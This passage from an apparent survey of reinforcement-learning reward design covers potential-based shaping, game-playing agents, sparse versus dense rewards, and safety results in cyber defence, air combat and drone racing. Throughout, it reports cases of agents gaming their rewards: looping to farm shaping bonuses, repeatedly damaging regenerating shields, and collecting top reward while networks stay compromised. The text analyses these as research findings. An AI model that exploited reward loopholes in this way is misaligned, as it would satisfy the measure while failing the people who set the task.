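The shortest-path potential sped up learning with both views, though with the larger view its advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant. Without shaping, the agent soon learned to avoid lava but often failed to find the opening. In 88% of the episodes that ran out of time, it never got past the lava line. The shortest-path potential guides the agent through the opening, but the straight-line potential can guide it into the lava.

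The bonus with no penalty for retreat failed in all 20 runs, ten in each task. The agents moved in loops, as the bicycle had. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever is worth about 2 with γ = 0.99, which is comparable to reaching the goal. These agents also had the fewest lava deaths, so they would have seemed the safest if judged by deaths alone.

The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths even though it satisfies the theorem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar explain this by calculating the shaping reward for a single step. Halfway to the goal, the potential is −0.5. Lava ends the episode, so its potential must be 0, and stepping into it earns 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5. The best step forward covers one cell of a journey of about 8.5 cells, so it earns only about +0.12.

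Over a whole episode, dying in the lava gives the agent no advantage. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether it dies or reaches the goal, and only reaching the goal also earns the task reward. But an agent that dies receives the rest of its shaping reward at once, while one that keeps going receives it gradually. Until the agent has learned to predict those later rewards, it rates stepping into the lava above continuing.

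The early deaths therefore result from a learning error, not from a risk that the reward makes worthwhile. They would still matter to anyone training a real robot. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted the increase from their calculation but did not include death rates in their pre-registered tests.

They also tried to steer the agent away from lava by lowering the straight-line potential by about 0.12 in cells next to it. Learning was no faster, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. This may be because, under the formula, the change reduces the reward for approaching the lava but also raises the reward for falling in from +0.5 to about +0.62.

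I would not read much into the exact percentages, which come from two small tasks and one set of training settings. The software also rescaled rewards during training, which changes how strongly the shaping acts. But the one-step calculation doesn't depend on these details, and it applies wherever a potential is negative and an episode can end in disaster.

### Adding a constant

Raising the potential by a constant c everywhere except in terminal states doesn't change the best policy, but it changes the reward by −c(1 − γ) on each ordinary step and by −c on the step that ends the episode. Raising Khabibullaev and Dandekar's straight-line potential by 1 would turn the +0.5 for falling into lava halfway to the goal into −0.5. It would also add a penalty of almost 1 to the final step into the goal, which would nearly cancel the reward for reaching it.

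They tested this shift on a different problem. In the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, looping until time ran out, while all 10 runs without shaping learned. When the potential is negative and γ is below 1, standing still earns a small reward at every step. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected 2.5 to 2.8 in undiscounted reward, compared with only about 2.1 for one that reached the goal. Shifting the potential turned the reward for standing still into a small cost, yet 2 of 10 runs still never learned, so that reward can't be the whole explanation, and the cause is unknown.

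Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shifting the potential by a constant can determine whether an agent learns at all in the time available. In Mountain Car, an agent rocks a car back and forth to get up a hill and loses 1 per step. They used a potential that rewarded speed and tried several shifts. The agent learned reliably only with no shift or with a shift that cancelled the penalty for each step, and the latter worked best. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, every shift that increased the reward per step left performance close to zero.

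Wiewiora's equivalence helps explain this. If the starting estimates are too high compared with the rewards, every action turns out worse than estimated, and the agent keeps switching to others. If they are too low, the first action it tries looks better than the rest, and it sticks with that one. Müller and Kudenko tested an agent on a 25×25 grid with the ideal potential, the true value of every state. It learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but failed to learn within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

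Shifting the potential by a constant that works for ordinary steps can cause problems when an episode ends. In another grid test, with a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.95, cancelling the penalty required lowering the potential by 20. The agent then received a shaping reward of about 20 wherever the episode ended, even if the time limit ended it. Some runs learned almost immediately, while others got stuck around the place where the time limit had once stopped them.

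### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to update the potential as the agent learns, for example by using its latest estimate of the chance of winning. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the reward uses the potential in force at each moment:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here k counts the steps. The potential credited when the agent arrives in a state must equal the potential charged when it leaves. If the agent receives 0.3 on arrival and an update then raises the charge on departure to 0.5, the difference of 0.2 doesn't cancel. If the values match and the potential is zero at the end, shaping doesn't change how policies rank from any fixed start.

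Bahrpeyma explains how this can fail in practice. Many agents store past steps and learn from them again later. If the software recalculates the arrival potential for a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the proof no longer applies. Recalculating both restores the cancellation for the current potential, but the agent's learning target then changes with every update. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn well under those conditions.

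Novelty bonuses change during training too, but an agent normally keeps the bonus when it leaves the new state, so the bonus can change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma describes corrections by Forbes and colleagues that take back every bonus by the end of the episode. In small grid worlds, agents with uncorrected bonuses settled on worse policies. In Montezuma's Revenge, though, the early corrections also removed the bonus's benefit, and agents did no better than without a bonus. A later version uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus so that an action that is worse for the task never looks better overall. This version kept the benefit in Montezuma's Revenge, but its guarantee holds only if training settles on a stable policy.

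## How have competitive game-playing agents combined winning with intermediate rewards?

Potential-based shaping lets a designer add intermediate rewards without changing the best policy, but the teams behind the best-known game-playing agents mostly used methods without that guarantee. Their agents optimized a weighted mix of goals, such as wins and points in KataGo. The teams then needed other ways to prioritize winning, such as subtracting the opponent's rewards or selecting agents by win rate.

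### Early StarCraft agents

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the enemy's base. *StarCraft II* (2017) introduced a research version of the game with two rewards. One depends only on whether the agent wins, ties or loses. The other is the change in the game's running score, which rises as a player mines resources and falls as the player loses units and buildings.

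*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) tried both a win-or-loss reward and a reward based on the game score. The win-or-loss reward worked well enough against weak opponents but poorly at a higher difficulty level. An agent that pursued the score could ignore an opening to attack the enemy's base and miss its best chance to win. The score also isn't zero-sum, so two players who mine without fighting can both score well.

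*Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) based its rewards on the supply difference, roughly how much larger the agent's forces are than the enemy's. The rewards add up to the supply difference at the end of the game, so this is a margin reward with no bonus for winning.

Rewards for damage can also go wrong when the damage heals. Dharna and colleagues describe small StarCraft battles in which agents earned rewards for reducing the enemy's hit points or shields. Because shields grow back, the agents learned to collect rewards for damaging the same shield repeatedly. Penalizing the agents for every point of shield the enemy recovered would have removed the incentive, just as a penalty for riding away from the goal would have stopped the bicycle from circling.

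### OpenAI Five's hand-set weights

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight for about 45 minutes, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019, made about 20,000 decisions per game. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, its designers set the rewards once, using their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. They modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but acknowledge that its guarantee doesn't apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after losing the gold.

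Some of the rewards were worth different amounts at different times:

| Event | Listed reward | After 10 minutes | After 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | 1.35 | 0.29 |
| Death of the hero | −1 | −0.6 | −0.13 |

Heroes become much stronger during a game and collect rewards faster towards the end. To keep the late game from dominating training, the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. This also made winning more important relative to the other rewards as the game went on.

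The designers made the rewards zero-sum by subtracting the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's own. If two teams gather gold equally fast, neither gets any net reward for it, so neither gains by prolonging a peaceful game.

They also had to decide how teammates should share rewards. If a hero earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is called team spirit. A hero who picks up 100 gold earns 0.6. With τ = 0 that hero keeps all of it, and with τ = 1 each of the five heroes gets 0.12. Full sharing matches the real goal, which is for the team to win, but it also rewards heroes for things their teammates did and so makes the gradient noisier. In a small test, no sharing worked best at the very start of training, and τ = 0.5 worked best somewhat later. In the main run the designers started at 0.3 and raised it. Team spirit was therefore partly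 a way to control gradient variance.

Discounting had a large effect on how much winning counted. The agent at first used a discount horizon of about three minutes, which reduced the value of a win ten minutes away from 5 to 0.18. With a 12-minute horizon, the same win is worth about 2.2. When the designers continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, up to 12 minutes, it won more often.

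Another small-scale run used a reward for winning alone, with a horizon of an hour. The agent learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155. A hand-written program rated about 100, and the version that beat the world champions rated 254. On this scale, a gap of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The agent played the opening less well than one with the full set of rewards but learned to coordinate fights near the end.

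OpenAI Five's risk-taking changed during training. Early versions sought big team fights, which led to a win in under 20 minutes if they went well and a long, slow defeat if they didn't. Later versions pressed hard when well ahead, and avoided fights to gather resources when behind. A trailing team with little time left should seek fights instead, but one with half the game to go may still expect to catch up, and the reward for gold encourages gathering in any case. The designers suspect that their rewards influenced the style of play, but they didn't test this.

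### Capture the Flag and evolved rewards

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues evolved the reward weights instead of setting them by hand. Their agents played Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can also tag opponents to send them back to their base.

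The capture-the-flag game awards points for events such as capturing a flag (6), picking one up (1) and tagging an opponent who is carrying one (2), but it has no penalty for letting the opponents score. Jaderberg and colleagues gave each of 30 agents its own reward weights for 13 events, including penalties for the bad ones, and set their initial sizes at random. From time to time, the training program used past matches to estimate which of two agents was more likely to beat the other. The weaker agent copied the stronger one's network and reward weights, and then the program occasionally raised or lowered a reward weight by 20%.

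Each agent therefore learned to maximise the reward from its own weighting of game events, while selection favoured weights that led to wins. These weights changed as the agents became more skilled, whereas Leela Zero Score, which also selected its networks by wins, kept the same reward throughout. Early in training, picking up the enemy's flag had a large weight. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled, and the agents spent more time defending their base.

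The resulting agents won more often than strong human players. An agent trained on the game's standard points stopped improving before it reached the level of those players, and an agent trained only on wins learned nothing. But both of these agents also lacked other parts of the full design. Two versions that differed only in whether their rewards were fixed or evolved provide a cleaner comparison. In a test without opponents, pairs with fixed rewards fetched 14 flags per match and pairs with evolved rewards fetched 23. That is a big improvement in finding flags and working together, but the test didn't measure play against a rival.

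The win-only agent's failure may reflect heavy discounting rather than a problem with win-only rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues report a discount factor of 0.99 at 15 steps a second, so a win was worth only about 1% of its full value 30 seconds before the end. If the win-only agent used the same setting, the result gave it almost no incentive for most of the match. OpenAI's win-only agent, which had a one-hour horizon, did learn.

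### AlphaStar's human strategies and special opponents

DeepMind returned to the win-or-loss reward, without discounting, to train AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) added other rewards because, unlike OpenAI, they worried that the agent would never discover whole families of strategies. An agent that fights well with ground troops gets worse when it first tries aircraft, because it must make thousands of good decisions before aircraft become useful.

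AlphaStar began by imitating human games. In some of its later training games, it was given a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which to construct buildings, and rewarded for following it. In others, it chose its own strategy. In both kinds of game, it was also penalized for departing from the policy it had learned by imitation. It chose its own strategies in the final evaluation against people.

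Vinyals and colleagues tested these ingredients in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus given strategies and rewards for following them | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was weaker than the game's own "Very Easy" computer player, which was rated 418. The last step, rewarding the agent for following strategies, added 140 points, enough to win about 69% of games against the previous version. The penalty added much more, so these rewards were useful but not the main reason for the improvement.

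Training an agent to beat itself can also teach it narrow habits. In the same tests, plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as self-play combined with extra games against old versions the agent struggled to beat. But its win rate against the past opponent it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the combination.

The full AlphaStar system trained a league of 12 agents to find such weaknesses. Three main agents had to beat every agent in the league. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Because an exploiter only had to beat its target, it could use a strategy that would fail against most opponents, which gave the main agents practice against unusual attacks. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding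 league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

The main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents had become robust. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a follow-up project, describes the same trend as a waste of computation, because the main agents learn little from exploiters that can't keep up. Its exploiters kept training so that they remained competitive.

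Later results suggest that league-trained agents may not be robust. Ding applied league training to the fighting game Street Fighter, where it took about 700 million steps, compared with 50 million for training two agents against each other. The league produced some of the highest-rated agents, but a new agent trained only to beat the best of them won 94% of the time. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. These leagues were much smaller than AlphaStar's, so the results don't show that AlphaStar had the same weakness.

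### Suphx and pay by rank

Training the Mahjong program *Suphx* only on its final rank among the four players would give every round in a game the same credit, however well the agent played it. Rewarding each round's score gives more specific feedback but can push a leader into needless risks, as in the earlier last-round example.

The Suphx team trained a neural network on the games of top human players to predict the final reward from the rounds so far. The agent's reward for each round was the change in this prediction. If a round raised the expected final reward from 1 to 3, the agent received 2, whatever the round's score. As in potential-based shaping, these changes add up to the last prediction minus the first. The ranking is known by the end of the game, so if the predictor is accurate, the total matches the real reward, apart from a constant. In a test of a million games, the agent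 trained this way ranked higher than one trained on round scores for the same amount of training.

Pay by rank changes how much risk is worth taking. Tenhou, the website where Suphx played, measures a player's long-term strength with the formula

stable rank = (5 × first places + 2 × second places) / fourth places − 2

To stay at rank 8, a player needs two first places to make up for each fourth place. This is equivalent to rewards of 5, 2, 0 and −10 for finishing first through fourth.

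Suppose it is the last round. The leader can attack, with a 40% chance of gaining 8,000 points and a 15% chance of losing 8,000 and dropping to third. Defending loses the leader 500 points on average and leads to second place 5% of the time. The player in fourth can try for a low-scoring hand, with a 50% chance of gaining 4,000 points, or a high-scoring one, with a 15% chance of gaining 12,000, but only the high-scoring hand is enough to reach third.

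| Position | Choice | Average points | Average pay by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Attack | +2,000 | 4.25 |
| First | Defend | −500 | 4.85 |
| Fourth | Cheap hand | +2,000 | −10 |
| Fourth | Expensive hand | +1,800 | −8.5 |

An agent that maximises points attacks when it is in first place and plays a low-scoring hand when it is in fourth, the last place. Rewarding rank instead of points reverses both choices. The leader gains nothing from extra points but could lose first place through a big loss. Only a gain large enough to pass someone helps the player in last, who can't fall any further.

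The heavy penalty for fourth also gives a player in third reason to be cautious. A gamble that ends in either second or fourth is worth taking only if the chance of finishing second is above 83%. On the Formula 1 points scale, by contrast, a driver in 12th has no points to lose.

Suphx's results on Tenhou fit this pattern. It won 22.8% of rounds, slightly fewer than the older program Bakuuchi, but it discarded a tile that gave an opponent the win in 10.1% of rounds, compared with Bakuuchi's 12.2%. It finished last in 18.7% of games, compared with 20.5% for a group of top human players. Other differences between the programs could also explain these figures.

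There is less evidence for gambling in last place. In one example, Suphx needed more than 12,000 points in the last round to escape fourth. Its ordinary policy chose a discard that made a win easy, but the win would have been too small. After the team retrained it on many simulated continuations from its starting hand, it chose the larger, less likely win and escaped last place. The reward had always favoured the gamble, but the policy hadn't learned to take it in that position. This retraining was too slow for online games, so the version on Tenhou played without it. The team had also written a rule that stopped Suphx from claiming a last-round win that would leave it in fourth, so its good play in last place did not come entirely from the reward.

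### Paying for aggression in fighting and racing games

In fighting games, a designer can adjust aggression with a single number. Ding's reward at each step, leaving out a scaling factor, is

λ × (damage dealt) − (damage taken)

plus a bonus at the end that depends on who won and how much health the winner had left. With λ = 1, hitting an opponent for 10 points while taking 20 costs the agent 10. With λ = 3, the same exchange earns 10. The agent then has a reason to accept any exchange in which it takes less than three times the damage it deals.

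Ding used λ = 3 for three older games, including Street Fighter II, and λ = 1 for two others, because these values worked well in practice, but reported no test of different values within one game. When λ is above 1, the step rewards are no longer zero-sum, since both fighters can gain reward by trading blows. An exchange of blows earns the same step reward whether a fighter is ahead or behind, so only the final bonus gives the agent a reason to protect a lead.

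In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to race in the game Gran Turismo 7 with no reward for winning. Under its eight-term reward, the agent earns 1 for each metre of progress. It also earns 3 for each metre it gains on a car between 20 metres behind and 40 metres ahead of it, and loses 3 for each metre that car gains on it. The other terms penalise cutting corners, hitting barriers, touching other cars and jerky steering.

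The agent still won consistently when it started last against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. A bonus for winning would have made little difference to its training because, at ten decisions a second, the discount factor of 0.9896 reduces a reward one minute away to about 0.2% of its value. The overtaking term rewards gains that the agent can make within a few seconds.

This design gives the agent little reason to drive carefully once it is winning. It keeps earning rewards for progress, and it drives from a camera view with no display of its position, so it can't easily judge how safe its lead is.

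The reward also penalizes aggression. Any contact with another car subtracts 6, as much as gaining two metres on a rival adds through the overtaking term, and a further penalty grows with the square of the difference in speed. After training, Lee and colleagues limited collisions again by picking from each run the version with the largest winning margin among those that spent less time in contact with other cars than the human champion did in the champion's worst race. Even so, on the fast Sarthe circuit the agent spent more time in contact overall than the champion. Lee and colleagues tested changes to the network and the training method but not to the reward terms, so it is unclear how much the overtaking reward contributed to the wins or the collisions.

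### Language models that play themselves

Language models can often start with the win-or-loss reward alone, because their earlier training already enables them to play and sometimes win. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained a small model against itself on simple games, including Kuhn poker, a version of poker with a three-card deck. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general reasoning also improved, although this training was only on games.

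The main difficulty in *SPIRAL* was noisy training updates. In Kuhn poker, the second player has an advantage. Suppose a model wins 40% of games from the first seat and 60% from the second. If the training program compares every result with the overall average of 50%, moves from the second seat look better than they are, and moves from the first look worse. These errors cancel out over many games but make each update noisier. *SPIRAL* therefore keeps a separate average for each seat. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning before it moved.

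## Do sparse or dense rewards produce the safer agent?

Many designers expect dense penalties to make an agent careful. An agent that loses a point whenever it enters a dangerous state gets a warning long before a disaster, while a reward given only at the end provides none. Others argue that every added penalty is the designer's guess about what matters, and an agent may learn to exploit a bad guess. Both sides have some experimental support. The size of the penalty for a crash also matters, however often rewards arrive.

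### Defending a computer network

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents to defend simulated computer networks. In their first simulator, Yawning Titan, between 2 and 50 machines form a chain. The attacker strikes on 90% of its turns and always succeeds. On each of 100 steps, the defender can scan the network, restore a machine or, in the larger version of the task, place a decoy. Bates and colleagues compared five rewards:

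| Reward | What the agent receives at each step |
|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine |
| Complex dense | −1 for each compromised machine, and charges for some actions, such as 0.5 for restoring a machine |

These rewards have different scales, so the researchers scored every agent by the number of compromised machines. They used the highest number reached during each step, because a defender that moves second can restore a machine before the step ends, and the ordinary reward then doesn't count the attack. A perfect defender scores 0 if it moves first and has decoys, but 0.9 if it moves second, since the attacker still gets in on 90% of steps.

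For each reward, network size and order of moves, they trained 25 agents and tested each one for 1,000 episodes. They also calculated CVaR, here the average score in the worst 5% of episodes, so a higher figure is worse. The agents with decoys, trained by PPO, had these results across all network sizes and orders of moves:

| Reward | Compromised machines | Worst 5% of episodes | Unsteadiness within a run (thousandths) | Spread between runs |
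|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 6.52 | 2.45 | 0.31 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | 2.33 | 0.12 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Agents trained on two of the sparse rewards had fewer than half as many compromised machines as agents trained on the dense ones, both on average and in the worst episodes. Training was also much steadier within each run.

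The spread between runs doesn't clearly favour sparse or dense rewards. It is normalised and based on each agent's own training reward, so it is a poor measure of how well different agents defended the network. The number of perfect agents is more informative. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on the sparse positive reward were perfect, as were all 25 trained on the positive-negative one. The other three rewards produced no perfect agents.

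No reward was reliable on the 50-machine network when the order of moves was random, which sometimes let the attacker move twice in a row. The positive-negative reward did best, but the 25 agents trained with it averaged 18.04 compromised machines. The best of those agents averaged 0.94.

### Why one sparse reward worked and another failed

Every episode starts with a clean network, so an agent rewarded for keeping it clean can earn rewards from the beginning. The sparse positive reward is sparse only in that very few of the network's possible states earn it, and a good defender can collect it on every step.

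The agent learns from the sparse negative reward only while it is losing badly. An unopposed attacker needs about 56 steps to take over 50 machines, and a defender that occasionally restores a machine can prevent a complete takeover. The penalty then stops, and the defender gets the same reward whether it holds one machine or all 50. When the attacker moved first, agents trained this way had 9.3 compromised machines on average across the network sizes, yet their average reward was 0.0, the best possible.

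The failure of the dense negative reward is more surprising because this reward is almost identical to the score. When the attacker moves first, a defender that always restores the right machine earns the maximum under both this reward and the sparse positive one. A wrong incentive therefore can't explain why none of the 25 densely rewarded agents learned to do this with 50 machines.

The size of the rewards may be part of the reason. A completely compromised network of 50 machines can lose the agent up to 5,000 in reward over an episode, while the sparse positive reward never totals more than 100. In a separate experiment, Bates and colleagues shifted the sparse positive reward by a constant. This shouldn't change the best policy, but at first it strongly affected performance. The training software put a joint limit on updates to the policy and the value estimates, so large errors in the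 value estimates left only small updates for the policy. After the researchers separated the two and adjusted some settings, the shift affected performance much less.

Large dense penalties could cause the same trouble. However, the dense rewards also did worse with DQN, which has no separate policy to update. Bates and colleagues mostly used default training settings, so rescaling the dense rewards might give better results.

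### A better average and a worse tail

The second simulator, MiniCAGE, is more like a company network, with 13 machines in three groups and 145 possible actions. The attacker starts on the users' machines and works through the enterprise machines towards an operational server. The simulator's standard reward is dense. It subtracts 0.1 a step for a compromised user machine, 1 for a compromised enterprise machine, 1 for each restoration and 10 whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server. In this simulator, the sparse negative reward subtracts 1 for a disruption and nothing for anything else. PPO agents did as follows:

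| Reward | Compromised machines | Worst 5% of episodes | Server disruptions per episode | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 0.47 |
| Standard dense | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 0.19 |

The two better sparse rewards had slightly lower averages than the dense reward, but their worst episodes were about 50% worse. Bates and colleagues attribute this to a higher chance of server disruption and suggest more tuning might fix it. The agents punished only for disruptions had the most disruptions.

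Agents trained on the dense reward protected the server well, but their strategy was questionable. Restoring a user machine carries the same penalty as leaving it compromised for ten steps, so the agents mostly restored enterprise machines and let the attacker reach those machines. The attacker gained privileged access to enterprise machines 21.8 times per episode, compared with 1.3 times under the sparse positive reward. The sparsely rewarded agents also restored fewer machines, 66 per episode instead of 86, even though they weren't penalized for restoring.

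An owner who mainly wants to avoid server disruption should therefore prefer the densely rewarded agent, even though it leaves more machines compromised on average. Bates and colleagues don't claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere. Their defending agents start each episode in the state they are rewarded for maintaining, whereas a racing agent has yet to reach its goal when the race starts.

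### Super Mario at the edge of a pit

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes safety tests of agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. A search program found a route through a level and recorded the places where a wrong move made death unavoidable. The researchers put each agent at or near these places and checked whether it survived the next 40 steps.

The dense reward gave the agent up to 5 per step for moving right, with a deduction for time and a penalty of 25 for dying. The sparse reward gave 10 for completing each of five segments of the level, 10 for a power-up and 1 for defeating an enemy. The penalty for dying was the same, but the researchers expected it to have more effect because the agent had less to gain. After 20,000 training episodes, however, the agents trained on the sparse reward died more often in all but one comparison.

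The sparsely rewarded agents also played worse in general, which the researchers suggest as a possible explanation. An agent that mistimes its jumps will fall into pits however large the penalty for dying. The discount factor was 0.9, so a reward of 10 for a segment that ended 50 steps later was worth only 0.05, and for much of the level the agent had almost nothing to learn from. Among the densely rewarded agents, those that scored higher also tended to die less, with a correlation of −0.7 between reward and failed tests.

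In both the Mario and Yawning Titan results, the reward that was easier to learn from produced the safer agents, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Dense rewards don't always make learning safer, though, as the early lava deaths under shaping showed.

### The price of a crash

A skilled agent can still be dangerous if dangerous moves increase its expected reward. Suppose the agent receives 1 for winning and 0 for either losing or being destroyed. A risky move raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55% and its chance of being destroyed from 1% to 30%. To maximize expected reward, the agent should make the move, because being destroyed earns the same reward as any other defeat.

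If the designer subtracts c for being destroyed, the two choices are worth

safe: 0.50 − 0.01c
risky: 0.55 − 0.30c

The safe move is better when the penalty c is above 0.05/0.29, or about 0.17. In general, the penalty has to exceed the risky move's extra chance of winning divided by its extra chance of crashing. With a penalty of 1, the agent will accept one more crash only if it brings more than one extra win.

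A penalty that suits a skilled agent can make a beginner stop trying, because a beginner rarely wins. A designer can avoid this by adding the penalty only after the agent has learned to win sometimes.

Reward designs for simulated air combat treat collisions in different ways. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that shoots down two opponents and then hits the arena boundary should still end with a net loss, so the penalty for hitting the boundary exceeds the reward for two kills. A manoeuvre that adds a 10% chance of hitting it must therefore bring more than 0.2 extra kills on average to be worthwhile. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives the agent its final reward for a missile hit but not for ramming the opponent.

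### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

In August 2020, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16 fighters. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules. An aircraft damages its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second is

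(3,000 − d)/2,500

which rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft loses when its health reaches zero or it drops below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasts 300 seconds is a draw. The simulator's own reward counted only the damage an agent dealt, with no deduction for the damage it took.

Under these rules, a win with 1% of health left counts the same as a win with no damage. Two aircraft flying head-on can both score hits, so an agent that aims better than its opponent can benefit from the exchange, whereas a pilot in a real aircraft has to consider surviving it.

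The winning agent, built by the small company Heron Systems, used this tactic. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which also entered the contest, notes that Heron's agent won by facing its opponents and shooting, which fighter pilots don't typically do. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes the strategy as hyper-aggressive and reports 213 kills against other agents. Heron's agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The pilot, quoted by The Next Web (2020), said he lost much of his "life" in the initial turn.

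Under the contest's rules, head-on attacks carried little penalty whatever reward Heron used in training, so the result is better evidence about scoring than about sparse and dense rewards. Pope and colleagues, on another team, used a different training method. They found the simulator's reward too rare to learn from and added dense rewards based on expert knowledge. Their agent came second and also beat an expert pilot 5–0.

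In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe how the organisers trained practice opponents using easier starting tasks and self-play. They warn that reward shaping often encourages unintended behaviour and argue that well-chosen easier tasks can make shaping unnecessary, but nobody compared the methods for safety.

### Racing drones in a crowd

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) used a dense reward to train drones to race in groups of four. Fifty times a second, each drone earns a reward equal to the number of metres it has just moved closer to the next gate. It also earns a bonus for its current position, from 0.01 in first place down to 0.0025 in last. It loses reward for turning quickly and for coming within 20 centimetres of another drone. A crash carries a penalty of at least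 1 and usually ends the drone's race.

A drone that crashes loses much more reward from missing the rest of the race than from the crash penalty. At 15 metres per second, a drone earns 0.3 per step for progress, so with a discount factor of 0.985 its future progress is worth about 0.3/0.015 = 20, ignoring deductions. By the same calculation, staying in first place instead of last is worth only 0.5. A trailing drone would therefore lose almost as much by crashing as the leader would, and it has little to gain from a risky move. Under a pure win-or-loss reward, a drone that is sure to lose the race gives up no reward by crashing.

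Geles and colleagues trained each drone against a league of its own earlier versions and a fixed group of other policies, including some that had trained alone and ignored their rivals. They then raced copies of the same policy against each other in groups of up to eight. The league-trained drones crashed in 23.3% of cases on average, compared with 78.0% for drones trained alone. Races between four solo-trained drones had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate.

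The reward doesn't explain most of this difference. The solo drones also lost future progress when they crashed, but they had never met another drone in training and couldn't observe one in a race. In a separate test, Geles and colleagues examined the reward's effect more directly by varying the penalty for flying close to a rival. A higher penalty made the drones slower and safer, and a lower one made them faster and riskier.

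The researchers also ran 64,000 simulated races between drones trained in different ways. The solo-trained drones had the most first places even though they crashed the most. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that such drones may be the better choice if only first place counts. As in the earlier calculation, but now with measured crash rates, the more reckless racer can be the better one when crashing carries no penalty.

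In real races, the league-trained drones flew against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. He completed all ten solo time trials. In five races against a single drone, he completed an average of 53% of the distance before crashing or finishing, while the drone completed 100%. In four races against three drones, he averaged 58% and the drones averaged 92%. Schaepper said that falling behind early often leads human pilots to take riskier lines.

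Geles and colleagues report that their drones kept consistent safety margins whether they were ahead or behind, which fits their small reward for rank. Pasumarti and colleagues' drones, which earned large bonuses for leading, slowed down once their rival had crashed. However, the league-trained drones led Schaepper most of the time, so these races provide little evidence of how they behave when trailing a human.

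### Penalising risk directly

A designer can also have the agent maximise something other than its average return, such as CVaR or the average minus a penalty for variance. Another option is stochastic dominance, which compares whole distributions of returns. One choice dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of return, and more likely to reach some levels.

None of these objectives accounts for harm that the reward leaves out. The risky move described earlier raises the chance of winning to 55% and the chance of being destroyed to 30%. If the reward includes no extra penalty for being destroyed, this move dominates the safe one. Its variance is slightly lower, 0.2475 instead of 0.25, and CVaR at 5% is 0 for both.

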